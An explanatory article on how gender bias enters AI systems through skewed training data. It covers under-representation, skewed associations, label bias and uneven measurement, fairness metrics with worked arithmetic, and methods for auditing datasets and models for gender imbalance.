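# Gender bias in AI systems: how models copy and amplify imbalance in their training data

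## Training data, gender bias and the four ways records can be skewed

Gender bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system treats or portrays people according to their gender. A résumé filter that passes over qualified women is biased in this way, as is an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman. These systems are machine-learning models, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The examples are records of people, and some collections include far fewer women than men. Others include equal numbers but show women and men in different roles, or repeat the judgments of assessors who held them to different standards.

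*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that "biased data", a common explanation for gender bias in AI, covers too many different faults to help anyone repair one. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She adds pictures of women until the data has equal numbers of women and men, and the detector gets better at recognising women's smiles. Her co-worker has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, and it seldom picks women. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the model learns from human assessors' ratings, and the new ratings are skewed against women in the same way as the old ones.

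### How a model learns from examples

A hospital that wants to flag patients who may have a heart condition can train a model on its past records. The records supply features, which are things known about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms. They also supply the label that the model has to predict, which is 1 if doctors diagnosed the condition and 0 if they did not. The model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a patient's features into a score between 0 and 1. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. The procedure compares each score with the label, averages the errors, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, repeating this until the average stops falling. One common error measure is the squared difference between the score and the label. A score of 0.7 has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the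 label is 1, and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if the label is 0.

Because the procedure lowers the average error over everybody, the group with more records has more influence on the result. If 9,000 of 10,000 records come from men, the average error is 0.9 × the men's error + 0.1 × the women's error. An adjustment that slightly reduces the men's error therefore lowers the average even if it increases the women's error by almost nine times as much.

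The label affects the model even more directly, because the model learns to predict the recorded answer, right or wrong. Squared error is smallest when the score for each type of patient equals the share of those patients whose label is 1. Suppose doctors missed the condition in half the women who had it. If the features reveal who is a woman, as they often do even without a gender column, the score that minimises the error for women is half their true risk.

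To turn scores into decisions, the hospital must choose a threshold, say 0.5, and refer everyone who scores above it. If a missed illness is worse than a needless test, it should choose a lower threshold. Developers also hold back some records, called the test set, to check how well the model works on people whose records were not used to fit it.

Language models also learn from features and labels. The features are the preceding words and the label is the next word in the text, so nobody has to write labels by hand. Whatever pattern of "he" and "she" the text contains is therefore part of the labels the model learns to predict.

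### Measures that compare women and men

Suppose the test set contains 100 men, 50 of whom have the condition, and 100 women, 20 of whom have it. The model flags 50 men, 40 of them correctly, and 15 women, 12 of them correctly.

| Measure | Meaning | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | share of the group that the model flags | 50/100 = 50% | 15/100 = 15% |
| True positive rate | share of ill people that the model flags | 40/50 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
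| False negative rate | share of ill people that the model misses | 10/50 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | share of flagged people who are ill | 40/50 = 80% | 12/15 = 80% |

The model's positive predictive value is the same for both genders, and four in five of the women and men it flags are ill. Its true positive rate, the share of ill patients it flags, is 20 percentage points lower for women. Both figures are correct, but positive predictive value doesn't count missed cases, so it is of little use to a woman whose illness the model failed to flag.

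Two further measures, calibration and AUC, apply to scores before anyone sets a threshold. Calibration means that among people given a predicted risk of, say, 10%, about 10% have the outcome. If 200 men and 200 women all get a score of 10%, and 20 of the men but 40 of the women are ill, the score is calibrated for men (20/200 = 10%) but understates women's risk by half (40/200 = 20%). AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average. If ill patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

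The disagreement in the table has a general cause, which is that the condition is more common among the men. Call the share of a group that has the outcome its base rate, and the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags the false positive rate. The definitions then tie four quantities together:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value] × true positive rate

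For the men this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for the women 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 3.75%. If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, they cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates unless prediction is perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score that is calibrated by construction. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives. A gap in true positive rates can therefore appear even when every record is accurate and a given score corresponds to the same probability in both groups. Such a gap is a reason to check the data for faults, but it does not prove there is one.

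Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the dispute to educational and employment tests in the 1960s. They show that, when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three criteria: equal selection rates at every threshold, equal error rates, and calibration. For example, calibration conflicts with equal selection rates because a calibrated score averages out to the base rate in each group. Groups with different base rates must therefore have different average scores, and some threshold will select them at different rates. Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of such tests can certify a model as fair, because as long as the two groups' data differ, there is always another test that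 the model fails.

### Four kinds of skew

Under-representation means one gender has too few training examples compared with a stated reference, such as the population the system will serve. For example, the smile detector might be trained on 9,000 pictures of men and 1,000 of women, although half its users are women. If half the people in each group are smiling, every label is right and the same camera took every picture, the only flaw is the count, and more pictures of women will help.

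Underrepresentation has to be measured against an explicit reference, such as a group's share of the population or equal numbers, because a sample can match the population and still include few members of a group. Suresh and Guttag note that a group making up 5% of a population will make up 5% of a perfect sample, and the model may still perform poorly on it. In a representative sample of breast cancer patients, for example, men appear in proportion to their share of patients but are far outnumbered by women.

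A skewed association exists when a gender appears with some role, object or outcome more or less often than its overall share in the data predicts. Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of women and 500 of men, all equally sharp and accurately captioned. If 100 of them show a kitchen and 80 of those show a woman, the association is skewed, because women's overall share predicts 50. Real collections usually have other faults as well. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million figures in a widely used set of web images and captions. About 42% were men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Men also appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their baseline share predicted.

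An association in training data can be accurate and still skewed. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so in an accurate set of photos of those chief executives, 5% would have shown women. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and they treat whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that share as a question of values. Google changed its results to show more women.

Label bias means that the recorded outcome the model learns to predict is itself the product of unequal treatment. It can occur even in a file that looks balanced. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men with equally complete résumés apply for a job, and 500 of the women and 400 of the men are suited to it. Assessors who are harder on women approve 400 suited applicants of each sex. The file shows equal numbers of applicants and equal approval rates, but one in five suited women has the wrong label. Only outside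 evidence of who could do the work would reveal the error. More often, label bias produces a lower approval rate for women and so occurs together with a skewed association. A lower approval rate alone is weak evidence of label bias, since base rates can differ for other reasons.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much damage wrong labels do. They deliberately corrupted training data and tested the resulting models on uncorrupted records. One dataset of chest X-rays was close to balanced, with 54% men and signs of disease in about 41% of men's records and 40% of women's. The gap in true positive rate between men and women started at 1 percentage point. It rose to 9 points when they changed a fifth of the women's positive labels to negative, and to 48 when they changed all of them. Deleting every woman from the training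 data instead produced a gap of 6 points. On a second dataset, census records used to predict high income, the gap rose from 8 points to 21 whether they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners or removed all the women. They injected these errors in known amounts, but the number of wrong labels in a real dataset is usually unknown. Still, the comparison explains the co-worker's failure, because adding more women's records helps little when their labels are wrong.

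Ceccon and colleagues could see the harm because their test labels were intact, but an auditor often has only flawed labels. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), which studies age, not gender, found that checking a model against biased labels misstated its true disparities, and calls this the "biased ruler" effect. In the same experiments, a training set with balanced age groups but biased labels still made the bias worse.

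*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses simulated lending data to separate two ways unequal treatment can get into a label. Women may repay less often because of past disadvantage, in which case the record is accurate and the problem is the disadvantage behind it. Or they may repay as often as men but have their repayments recorded incorrectly. In the simulation, the model predicted actual repayment less accurately as the errors in the record increased.

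Uneven measurement occurs when the features describe one gender less accurately or less fully than the other. For example, a clinic might have 500 women and 500 men who are ill equally often and are all diagnosed by the same reliable laboratory test, but its nurses might take men's pain levels from a questionnaire and guess women's by eye. If the averages agree, pain is not associated with either gender, but the women's figures vary widely around the true values. A model can learn less from them, so its AUC will tend to be lower for women. Suresh and Guttag cite evidence that doctors more often miss or misdiagnose conditions in women when self-reported pain is a symptom. Such a diagnosis is uneven measurement when the model uses it as a feature, and label bias when the model is trained to predict it.

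Suresh and Guttag also give a formal reason why a remedy for one kind of skew does not work for another. They describe data collection as three functions: one draws a sample of people, one turns their true features into recorded features, and one turns the true outcome into the recorded label. Collecting more records changes only the sampling, so it cannot correct a fault in how features or labels are produced, because the new records pass through the same faulty function.

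### Unequal decisions and stereotyped portrayals

Biased decisions cause allocational harm, where a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group, while biased portrayals cause representational harm, where it diminishes or stereotypes the group. Amazon's recruiting tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women", risked causing allocational harm. An image search that shows only male chief executives causes representational harm, even if nobody loses a job as a result.

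Both allocational and representational harms can affect either gender. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) swapped the stated gender of a person in a decision task and checked whether the probability of a favourable answer changed. Men were at a disadvantage in five of six models. The paper classes this as an allocational harm if an application acts on the answer. It also found ratings that treated violence against a man as more acceptable than violence against a woman, which it classes as a representational harm because the judgements are hypothetical.

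The measures in the table above suit decisions, which can be checked against an outcome, but a portrayal has no equivalent outcome. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) argues that loose definitions have led to invalid measuring instruments, and proposes separating a system's behaviour from its effect on people. On that view, a count of female nurses in generated pictures measures behaviour, and separate evidence is needed to show whether the pictures change what viewers believe or how they feel.

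### Copying a skew and enlarging it

Women appear in 80% of the kitchen photographs discussed earlier. A model that puts women in 80% of the kitchens it generates replicates the skew in its training data, while one that puts them in 90% amplifies it. Several formulas for amplification exist, and they can give different results. Whether a model's output counts as skewed also depends on the baseline. Compared with parity (50%), both models overrepresent women. If women were 90% of the people who work in such kitchens, the second model would match the workforce while exaggerating the skew in its training data.

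Girrbach and colleagues tested whether models copy gender skew from their training data, using more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". They counted how often each word accompanied images of women and of men, then measured the gender lean for the same word in two models. One was CLIP, which matches images to text. The other was the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose training data came from a larger collection related to the one they had counted. A straight-line fit to the data predicted roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in the models' lean across categories. This is strong evidence that the lean comes from the data, but it doesn't show whether the models amplify it, because a model that doubled every skew would fit a straight line just as well.

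### What "gender" means in these records

Most datasets record gender as one of two values, which researchers often infer from names, captions or appearance without asking the people concerned. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) used a tool that infers gender from first names and returns only male or female. The study excluded authors whose gender the tool could not infer. It also excluded authors with the most common Chinese and Korean surnames, because the tool does poorly on first names from those countries, so the tool's limits also reduced the study's coverage of those nationalities. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) searched image captions for gendered words and kept a picture only if two captions agreed on one of the two genders. Girrbach and colleagues used models to label gender from a person's appearance. They state that these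 labels record perceived gender, not identity, and they found that the labeller sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was not visible.

Guesses about gender can be accurate overall and still be wrong for every non-binary person in a dataset. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, labelled computer science professors by first name and used photographs when the name was unclear. The labels matched the professors' own survey answers for 794 of 811 people, or 98%. The 17 errors included all 15 non-binary respondents. Student coders looking at photographs had identified three of them as non-binary, but the name-based step came first and had already labelled those three as men or women.

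Records can still be skewed when people state their own gender. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six collections of recorded speech in which speakers had done so. Three offered only male and female. The largest, Common Voice, had 94,911 speakers and offered "transgender" and "non-binary" as options, but no speaker had openly chosen either. Fairspeech's creators left out recordings by non-binary speakers because there were too few. Across the six collections, the share of speakers whom the audit could identify as queer ranged from 0 to 1.4%. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that fixed, mutually exclusive options put some people off, and that others have good reason not to disclose.

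Generated images also provide little data on nonbinary people. When *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) added "nonbinary" to the options of a labelling model, the model applied it to 332 of 5,675,715 figures, too few to analyse. The little evidence on error rates is discouraging. Sheppard and colleagues cite an earlier test on Common Voice in which some speech models favoured men and others women, but all did markedly worse for speakers who gave their gender as "other". That group had between 8 and 86 speakers, depending on the language.

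## How imbalance is found in a dataset

An auditor who knows only the gender of each person in a dataset can start by counting the people of each gender and comparing their shares with a reference, such as the population the system will serve. Other checks need the role or outcome attached to each person, an independent measurement of that outcome, or a trained model to test.

### Head counts and reference populations

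A head count compares a gender's share of the data with a reference share. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which fewer than 18% of Wikipedia biographies were about women. That is more than 32 percentage points below parity. The shortfall could be smaller or larger if the reference were instead women's share of the people who meet Wikipedia's standards for an article, which would take another count to find.

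Thaler and colleagues also examined Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the language model OLMo. For 220 occupations, they counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title, then measured how far women's share of those words was from 50%. Construction jobs scored 0.37 because the words around them were mostly male. Healthcare support jobs scored only 0.01 because the words were split almost evenly between women and men. But women hold most healthcare support jobs in the United States, so a nearly even split under-represents them relative to the workforce.

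A dataset can also be compared with film and television. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) cites content analyses in which men were 80.5% of working characters on US screens. In a set of films from several countries, women were 15.7% of doctors and 5.9% of professors, but 77.8% of nurses. If women were 30% of the doctors in a text collection, their share would be below parity but nearly twice that in the films.

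Even official statistics may not match the data closely. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares a model's stories about workers with US labour statistics. Those statistics have no single entry for "scientist", so the paper uses the broader category of life, physical and social science occupations. It treats the workforce figures as a reference point, not as a target that models should match.

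Counting women and men separately from age and race can also hide gaps. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues, 2025) scores five face datasets in two ways. The first score is the average share of expected age, gender and race groups that appear at all. The second divides the size of the smallest combination of age, gender and race by the size of the largest. If the smallest has 50 pictures and the largest has 1,000, the score is 0.05. A single empty combination makes the second score 0 even if all the others are the same size, so a score of 0 shows that a gap exists but not how widespread the imbalance is. Even the two best datasets, FairFace and UTKFace, had no usable data for some age bands, such as infants and people over 70.

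A dataset can also contain more words for one gender while linking most occupations to the other. Gadhia and colleagues examined about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses used to fine-tune OLMo 3, a later version of OLMo. Female words, such as "she" and "woman", were 7.7% more frequent than male ones, but most of the 15 occupations they checked were mentioned mainly in connection with men.

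### Shares, lift and mutual information

Association measures use the role or object that appears with each person. The plainest is a share:

women's share of a role = women in the role / (women in the role + men in the role)

In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues calculated the shares of men and women for 212 verbs in imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with what people are doing. Women were 67% of the people cooking. Men were the majority for 64.6% of the verbs, and for nearly half the verbs one gender made up at least 70% of the people.

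Zhao and colleagues treated any share above 50% as a lean towards that gender. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) shows that this rule can get the direction wrong. In COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects, men are about 71% of the people overall and 56% of the people pictured with ovens. The rule counts ovens as leaning male, even though men appear with them less often than would be expected from their share of the whole set.

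If gender and ovens were unrelated, the proportion of pictures showing a man and an oven would equal the proportion showing a man multiplied by the proportion showing an oven. That gives 0.0129, or 129 pictures in every 10,000. The actual figure is 0.0103, or 103 pictures. Lift is the ratio of the actual figure to the expected one:

lift = P(gender and object) / [P(gender) × P(object)]

A lift of 1 means no association. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural logarithm of lift, so it is 0 when there is no association and negative when a pair is rarer than chance predicts. Normalised PMI (nPMI) puts this on a scale from −1, for a pair that never occurs together, to 1, for a pair that always does:

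nPMI = PMI / −ln P(gender and object)

| Ovens in COCO | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pictures per 10,000 | 103 | about 81 |
| Expected pictures per 10,000 | 129 | about 55 |
| Lift | 0.80 | about 1.5 |
| PMI | −0.23 | about 0.4 |
| nPMI | −0.05 | about 0.08 |

The women's figures follow from the men's because each picture in this subset is counted as showing either a man or a woman. Ovens are associated with women on every measure that adjusts for the surplus of men. The 50% rule gets the direction of the bias wrong whenever a gender's share of a role or object lies between 50% and its share of the whole set. In COCO, that includes every object for which men's share is between 50% and 71%.

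Subtracting the men's PMI from the women's gives a figure that is easier to interpret. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, point out that the object's overall frequency cancels out, leaving:

PMI gap = ln [P(object given a woman) / P(object given a man)]

For ovens, the gap is about 0.61, which means a picture of a woman is about 1.8 times as likely to include an oven as a picture of a man is. Valentini and colleagues found a gap of 1.32 for "nurse" in English Wikipedia, so the word was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones.

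The counts also give a margin of error. When a word is rare compared with the gendered words, the standard error of the natural log of its female-to-male ratio is roughly the square root of (1/f + 1/m), where f and m are the numbers of times it appears near female and male words. Suppose female and male words are equally common, and a job title appears 30 times near female words and 10 times near male ones. The ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 6.1. With counts of 3 and 1, the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run from 0.3 to 29, too wide to show a lean either way.

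This uncertainty matters when an auditor ranks thousands of labels by how skewed they are. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) ranked the nearly 20,000 labels in Open Images, a photo collection. PMI put rare labels at the top, such as "treggings", which had 126 pictures, because a single picture of a man can produce a huge ratio. Ranking by a label's rate among women minus its rate among men favoured common labels such as "beauty" and "fashion", and all of the top 100 had at least 6,104 pictures. The top 100 under nPMI included labels with as few as 34 pictures and as many as 270,748. Aka and colleagues therefore recommend nPMI for large sets of labels, but they leave open whether it works as well for small ones, such as loan decisions.

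### Label audits

No association measure can show whether the labels are right. A label audit checks recorded outcomes against an independent measure of the same thing.

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its doctors missed a disease more often in women. It randomly picks 200 women and 200 men from its records, whatever their recorded diagnosis, and gives them all a reliable laboratory test. The test finds the disease in 40 women and 40 men. If the doctors had diagnosed 24 of those 40 women and 36 of those 40 men, they had caught 60% of the cases in women and 90% of the cases in men. The clinic has to include people recorded as healthy because the doctors may have missed their illness. It can check features for uneven measurement in the same way, for example by comparing recorded blood pressure with a careful second reading.

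The second measure must not share the fault of the first, which is often the hard part. Asking another panel of assessors to rate the same job applicants would reveal little if both panels were harder on women. Aka and colleagues describe a related problem in image collections, where annotators may systematically leave out some valid tags, or a model may choose which tags people get to verify. Someone using the tags then can't tell whether an object is absent from an image or was just left untagged.

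*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines age, which is unusually easy to check objectively. Human coders judged the women in Google image results to be younger than the men on average. Because the coders might have guessed women's ages too low, the study also used photographs of celebrities with published birth dates. The women were still younger, by 6.5 years in 451,562 images from IMDb and by 3.3 years on Wikipedia, so errors in guessing age cannot explain the whole gap.

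Guilbeault and colleagues then compared Google's images with the US census, which showed no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce. They compared by industry because the census figures did not give age and gender together for each occupation. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in the images men were older. The comparison shows that the images differ from the workforce even when they are labelled correctly.

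### Results broken down by gender

An auditor can calculate a trained model's true positive rate, or any other measure, separately for women and men. The results depend on who is in the test set. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) demonstrated this in *Choose Your Lenses* with a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. For each occupation, they calculated the difference in precision (positive predictive value) between women and men, then correlated it with the share of women in the occupation's training examples. For the same model, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test set but −0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation for the difference in true positive rate changed little, from 0.78 to 0.75.

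Precision changes with the number of real positives in the test set. Suppose a model recognises 80% of nurses of either gender and wrongly labels 1% of everyone else as nurses. The test set contains 100 female nurses, 10 male nurses, and 1,000 women and 1,000 men in other jobs. Among women, the model labels 80 nurses correctly and 10 other people wrongly, for a precision of 89%. Among men, it labels 8 nurses correctly and 10 other people wrongly, for a precision of 44%. Adding 90 male nurses to the test set would raise the men's precision to 89% without any change to the model.

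Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets for measuring a model's bias. The original mix still helps predict how often the model's positive answers will be wrong in practice, if real users come in the same proportions.

Average accuracy for each gender can also hide gender gaps that run in opposite directions in different racial groups. Bahiru and colleagues trained a classifier on UTKFace to tell women's faces from men's. It correctly classified 55% of Black women and 92.5% of Black men, but 88% of East Asian women and 70% of East Asian men. Averaging the results by gender alone would partly cancel these gaps.

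If the test labels are biased, the "biased ruler" effect described earlier applies to these results. Even with sound labels, a gap doesn't show what caused it.

### Tests that swap only the gender

A gender-swap test gives a model two inputs that are identical except for the stated gender and compares its answers. It can be used even when there is no correct answer to check against. Gadhia and colleagues combined 15 occupations, two levels of education and two genders into 60 profiles, and asked OLMo 3 to write stories about each person. Before any fine-tuning, the model's stories about women were more varied in content than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations, and portrayed their subjects slightly more favourably, by 0.20 standard deviations. Occupation had a much larger effect on how favourably people were portrayed, with a gap of 2.15 standard deviations between teachers, the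 most favourably portrayed, and mechanics, the least.

Other swap tests have a correct answer. WinoBias uses sentence pairs to test whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to. A pair might be "The mechanic repaired the secretary's car and sent her the bill" and the same sentence with "him". The pronoun refers to the secretary in both. A system that gets only the first right is relying on the stereotype that secretaries are women. Orgad and Belinkov report that most systems do poorly on the sentences that go against stereotype.

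A swap changes only the words the tester chooses to change. If a biography mentions a women's college, replacing "she" with "he" leaves that clue in place, so the test may understate how much the model relies on gender. The result also depends on the wording around the swapped word. Orgad and Belinkov cite a comparison in which different sentence templates gave bias scores that barely correlated. Because a swap tests the model, it cannot identify which training examples produced a difference in its output.

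### Embedding association tests

Language models represent a word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical directions. An embedding association test uses it to compare a word such as "engineer" with a set of female words and a set of male words:

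association = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) / standard deviation of all the similarities

Valentini and colleagues tested whether word embeddings add much to simple counting. They trained two kinds of embedding on Wikipedia and compared each occupation's gender association score with the real share of women in the job. The correlation was 0.71 for both kinds. It was 0.69 for the PMI gap, which uses word counts to compare how strongly an occupation is associated with female and male words. The usual significance test for embeddings, which shuffles the female and male words, found a statistically significant gender lean in only two occupations because each word list had just eight words. The PMI-based test found a significant lean in most occupations.

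Embeddings pick up some links that direct counts miss. "Nurse" can end up near "she" because both often appear near "caring", even if the two words seldom share a sentence. This helps when data is sparse, but it also means an auditor cannot trace a score back to particular passages.

The larger weakness is that the score may be a poor guide to how a system affects people. A résumé filter with a lower true positive rate for women overlooks qualified women, but it is unclear what happens to anyone when male names are closer to "career" than female names are. Orgad and Belinkov cite research finding that WEAT, the best-known embedding test, did not correlate with bias in actual tasks. A third of the papers they reviewed reported only measures of a model's internal representations.

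The results of similar tests for images depend on which pictures are used as examples of women and men. Girrbach and colleagues repeated their earlier comparison of web data with the image-matching model CLIP, using three sets of photographs. The data explained 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender lean when the photographs came from the audited collection, but as little as 57% when they came from elsewhere.

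### Audits of web-scale collections

Few organisations publish the data behind their largest models, so audits tend to use open collections. In one of these, Dolma, Thaler and colleagues found that only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male terms. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Dolma was too large to read in full, so they sampled up to 100,000 documents for each occupation.

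A smaller collection used to fine-tune OLMo was less lopsided, with men accounting for 61% of the gendered words near occupations. The male share was highest for computer and mathematical jobs, at 72%. For installation and repair, which employs mostly men, 52% of the gendered words were female.

Girrbach and colleagues analyzed all of LAION-400M, an image dataset, and found more men than women in it. Only 17% of the pictures with people showed both. Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Men also appeared more often with sports and with crime-related words. Although the dataset has more pictures of men, the negative tone and crime-related words portrayed them less favorably.

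These audits mostly search for two genders. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) uses a broader list of terms to study how filters treat web text before training. Its search of 102,727 English documents retained 70,925 sentences with gender terms in five categories, including non-binary and questioning. A list of this kind misses anyone whose gender the text doesn't state explicitly.

### Inferring gender that nobody recorded

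Web pages and photographs seldom come with gender labels, so auditors usually have to add them. For COCO, Zhao and colleagues used each picture's five captions. They labeled a picture by gender if any caption contained "man" or "woman", and dropped it if the captions mentioned both. The oven figures therefore leave out pictures of women and men together.

Girrbach and colleagues trained a classifier on 100,000 figures, most of which three other models had labelled identically. It was right for 97.2% of the figures held back from that pool, but selecting figures on which the models agreed had already removed many of the hard cases. On two outside datasets it was right 95% and 90% of the time, though labelling errors in the second dataset may have lowered the second score.

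Gadhia and colleagues could not rely on counting pronouns to identify characters' gender in their model's stories, because 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. They instead used a second language model to judge each character's gender, and its judgment matched the gender in the prompt for 90.5% of stories.

Methods that infer gender from names can have different error rates for women and men. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) checked its method on 2,351 researchers. The method was wrong for 2.4% of those it labelled men and 4.2% of those it labelled women. An older method was wrong for 1.8% of those it labelled men and 12.3% of those it labelled women.

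If the errors have nothing to do with the outcome, they make a gap look smaller, because each group contains some people from the other. The measured gap is then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of inferred women who are men − share of inferred men who are women)

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% for men and 60% for women, and the error rates among the ill patients match those for researchers. The newer method would shrink the 20-point gap to 18.7 points, and the older one to 17.2.

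Errors related to the outcome can exaggerate a skew instead. Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in a set of photographs are women, and a classifier mistakes 5 of them for men because they wear overalls. The audit will report that 15% of the mechanics are women, a figure that reflects the classifier's stereotype as well as the skew in the photographs. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier sometimes relied on clothing, so this could affect some of its labels, although their human check of 648 images found no cases where it confused women with men.

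Leaving out uncertain cases causes a different distortion. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) inferred public transport customers' gender from their first names, and the results matched the customers' survey answers 94% of the time. Keeping only names with more than 90% confidence would have raised accuracy but removed more women and riders of colour, so the study kept a lower cut-off. *The Legibility Gap* (2026), which covers 4.5 million scientists, found that name-based tools do much worse on East Asian names written in the Latin alphabet than on Western ones. The study of scientific teams described earlier excluded some authors because of this weakness.

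Auditors can test how much errors in name-based gender labels matter. *Who benefits from altmetrics?* (2023) estimated how often its labels were wrong, then added random errors at the same rate to check its results. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) measures how strongly a first name is associated with women or men on a continuous scale, instead of assigning a gender to each researcher, and compares citations by name. Its results therefore describe names, and any claim about the people who have them is only probable.

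### The methods compared

| Method | Kind of skew it can detect | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | Under-representation | Ignores roles and wrong labels; the result depends on the reference |
| Share of a role | Skewed association, if the genders are equally common overall | Can get the direction wrong when one gender dominates the dataset |
| Lift, PMI and nPMI | Skewed association, allowing for each gender's overall share | Cannot tell an accurate association from one caused by wrong labels; lift and PMI are unstable for rare labels |
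| Label audit | Label bias; uneven measurement, if it checks features | Needs an independent measure without the same fault |
| Results broken down by gender | Effects of under-representation or uneven measurement; effects of label bias if the test labels are sound | Does not identify the cause; some measures change with the make-up of the test set |
| Gender-swap test | A model's response to stated gender, which may come from a skewed association or label bias | Leaves other clues to gender in place; depends on wording; does not locate the cause in the data |
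| Embedding association test | Skewed association, including indirect links between words | Hard to trace to particular texts; a poor guide to bias in actual tasks |

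## Under-representation: what happens when one sex is scarce in the training data

Suppose levels of a blood marker run evenly from 0 to 100 in both sexes. Men are ill if their level is above 60, and women if theirs is above 40. A model sees the marker but not the patient's sex, and it has to pick one cut-off, above which it calls everyone ill. A cut-off of 50 wrongly flags the men between 50 and 60, who are 10% of all men, and misses the women between 40 and 50, who are 10% of all women. For any cut-off c from 40 to 60:

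overall error = men's share of the data × (60 − c)% + women's share × (c − 40)%

If 90% of the records come from men, raising the cut-off by one point removes errors on men equal to 0.9% of all records and adds errors on women equal to 0.1%. The best cut-off is therefore 60. The overall error is then only 2%, but all the errors are on women, and the model misses a third of the women who are ill.

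| Training data | Best cut-off | Overall error | Ill women missed | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% men | 60 | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| 50% men | anywhere from 40 to 60 | 10% | 0% at 40, 33% at 60 | 33% at 40, 0% at 60 |
| 10% men | 40 | 2% | 0% | 33% |
| Any mix, with sex as an input | 60 for men, 40 for women | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on equal numbers of men and women does not solve the problem. Every cut-off from 40 to 60 then gives the same 10% overall error, so training could produce a cut-off of 50, which splits the errors equally between the sexes, or 60, which leaves women as badly off as before. Giving the model the patient's sex solves the problem because the model can then use a different cut-off for each sex.

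The model still needs enough women in the data to place their cut-off accurately. If it uses the midpoint between the highest score among healthy women and the lowest among ill women, the cut-off will be off by about 4.5 points on average with 10 women and about 0.05 points with 1,000. Scarcity can therefore do harm in two ways, because a shared rule follows the majority and a separate rule for the minority rests on few records. Collecting ten times as many records in the same 90:10 ratio would make the separate rule more accurate but leave the shared cut-off at 60.

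AUC would not reveal the missed third. Within each sex, every ill person has a higher marker level than every healthy person, so the AUC is a perfect 1 for both women and men, whatever the mix.

### Gender Shades and the chest X-ray experiment

Ceccon and colleagues list *Gender Shades* (2018) among the influential articles that present under-representation as a key cause of discrimination by algorithms. In it, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as female or male, and found that the programs misclassified darker-skinned women most often. Bahiru and colleagues' results for Black and East Asian faces showed that recent face classifiers can still have large gaps in accuracy between the sexes, though not always against women.

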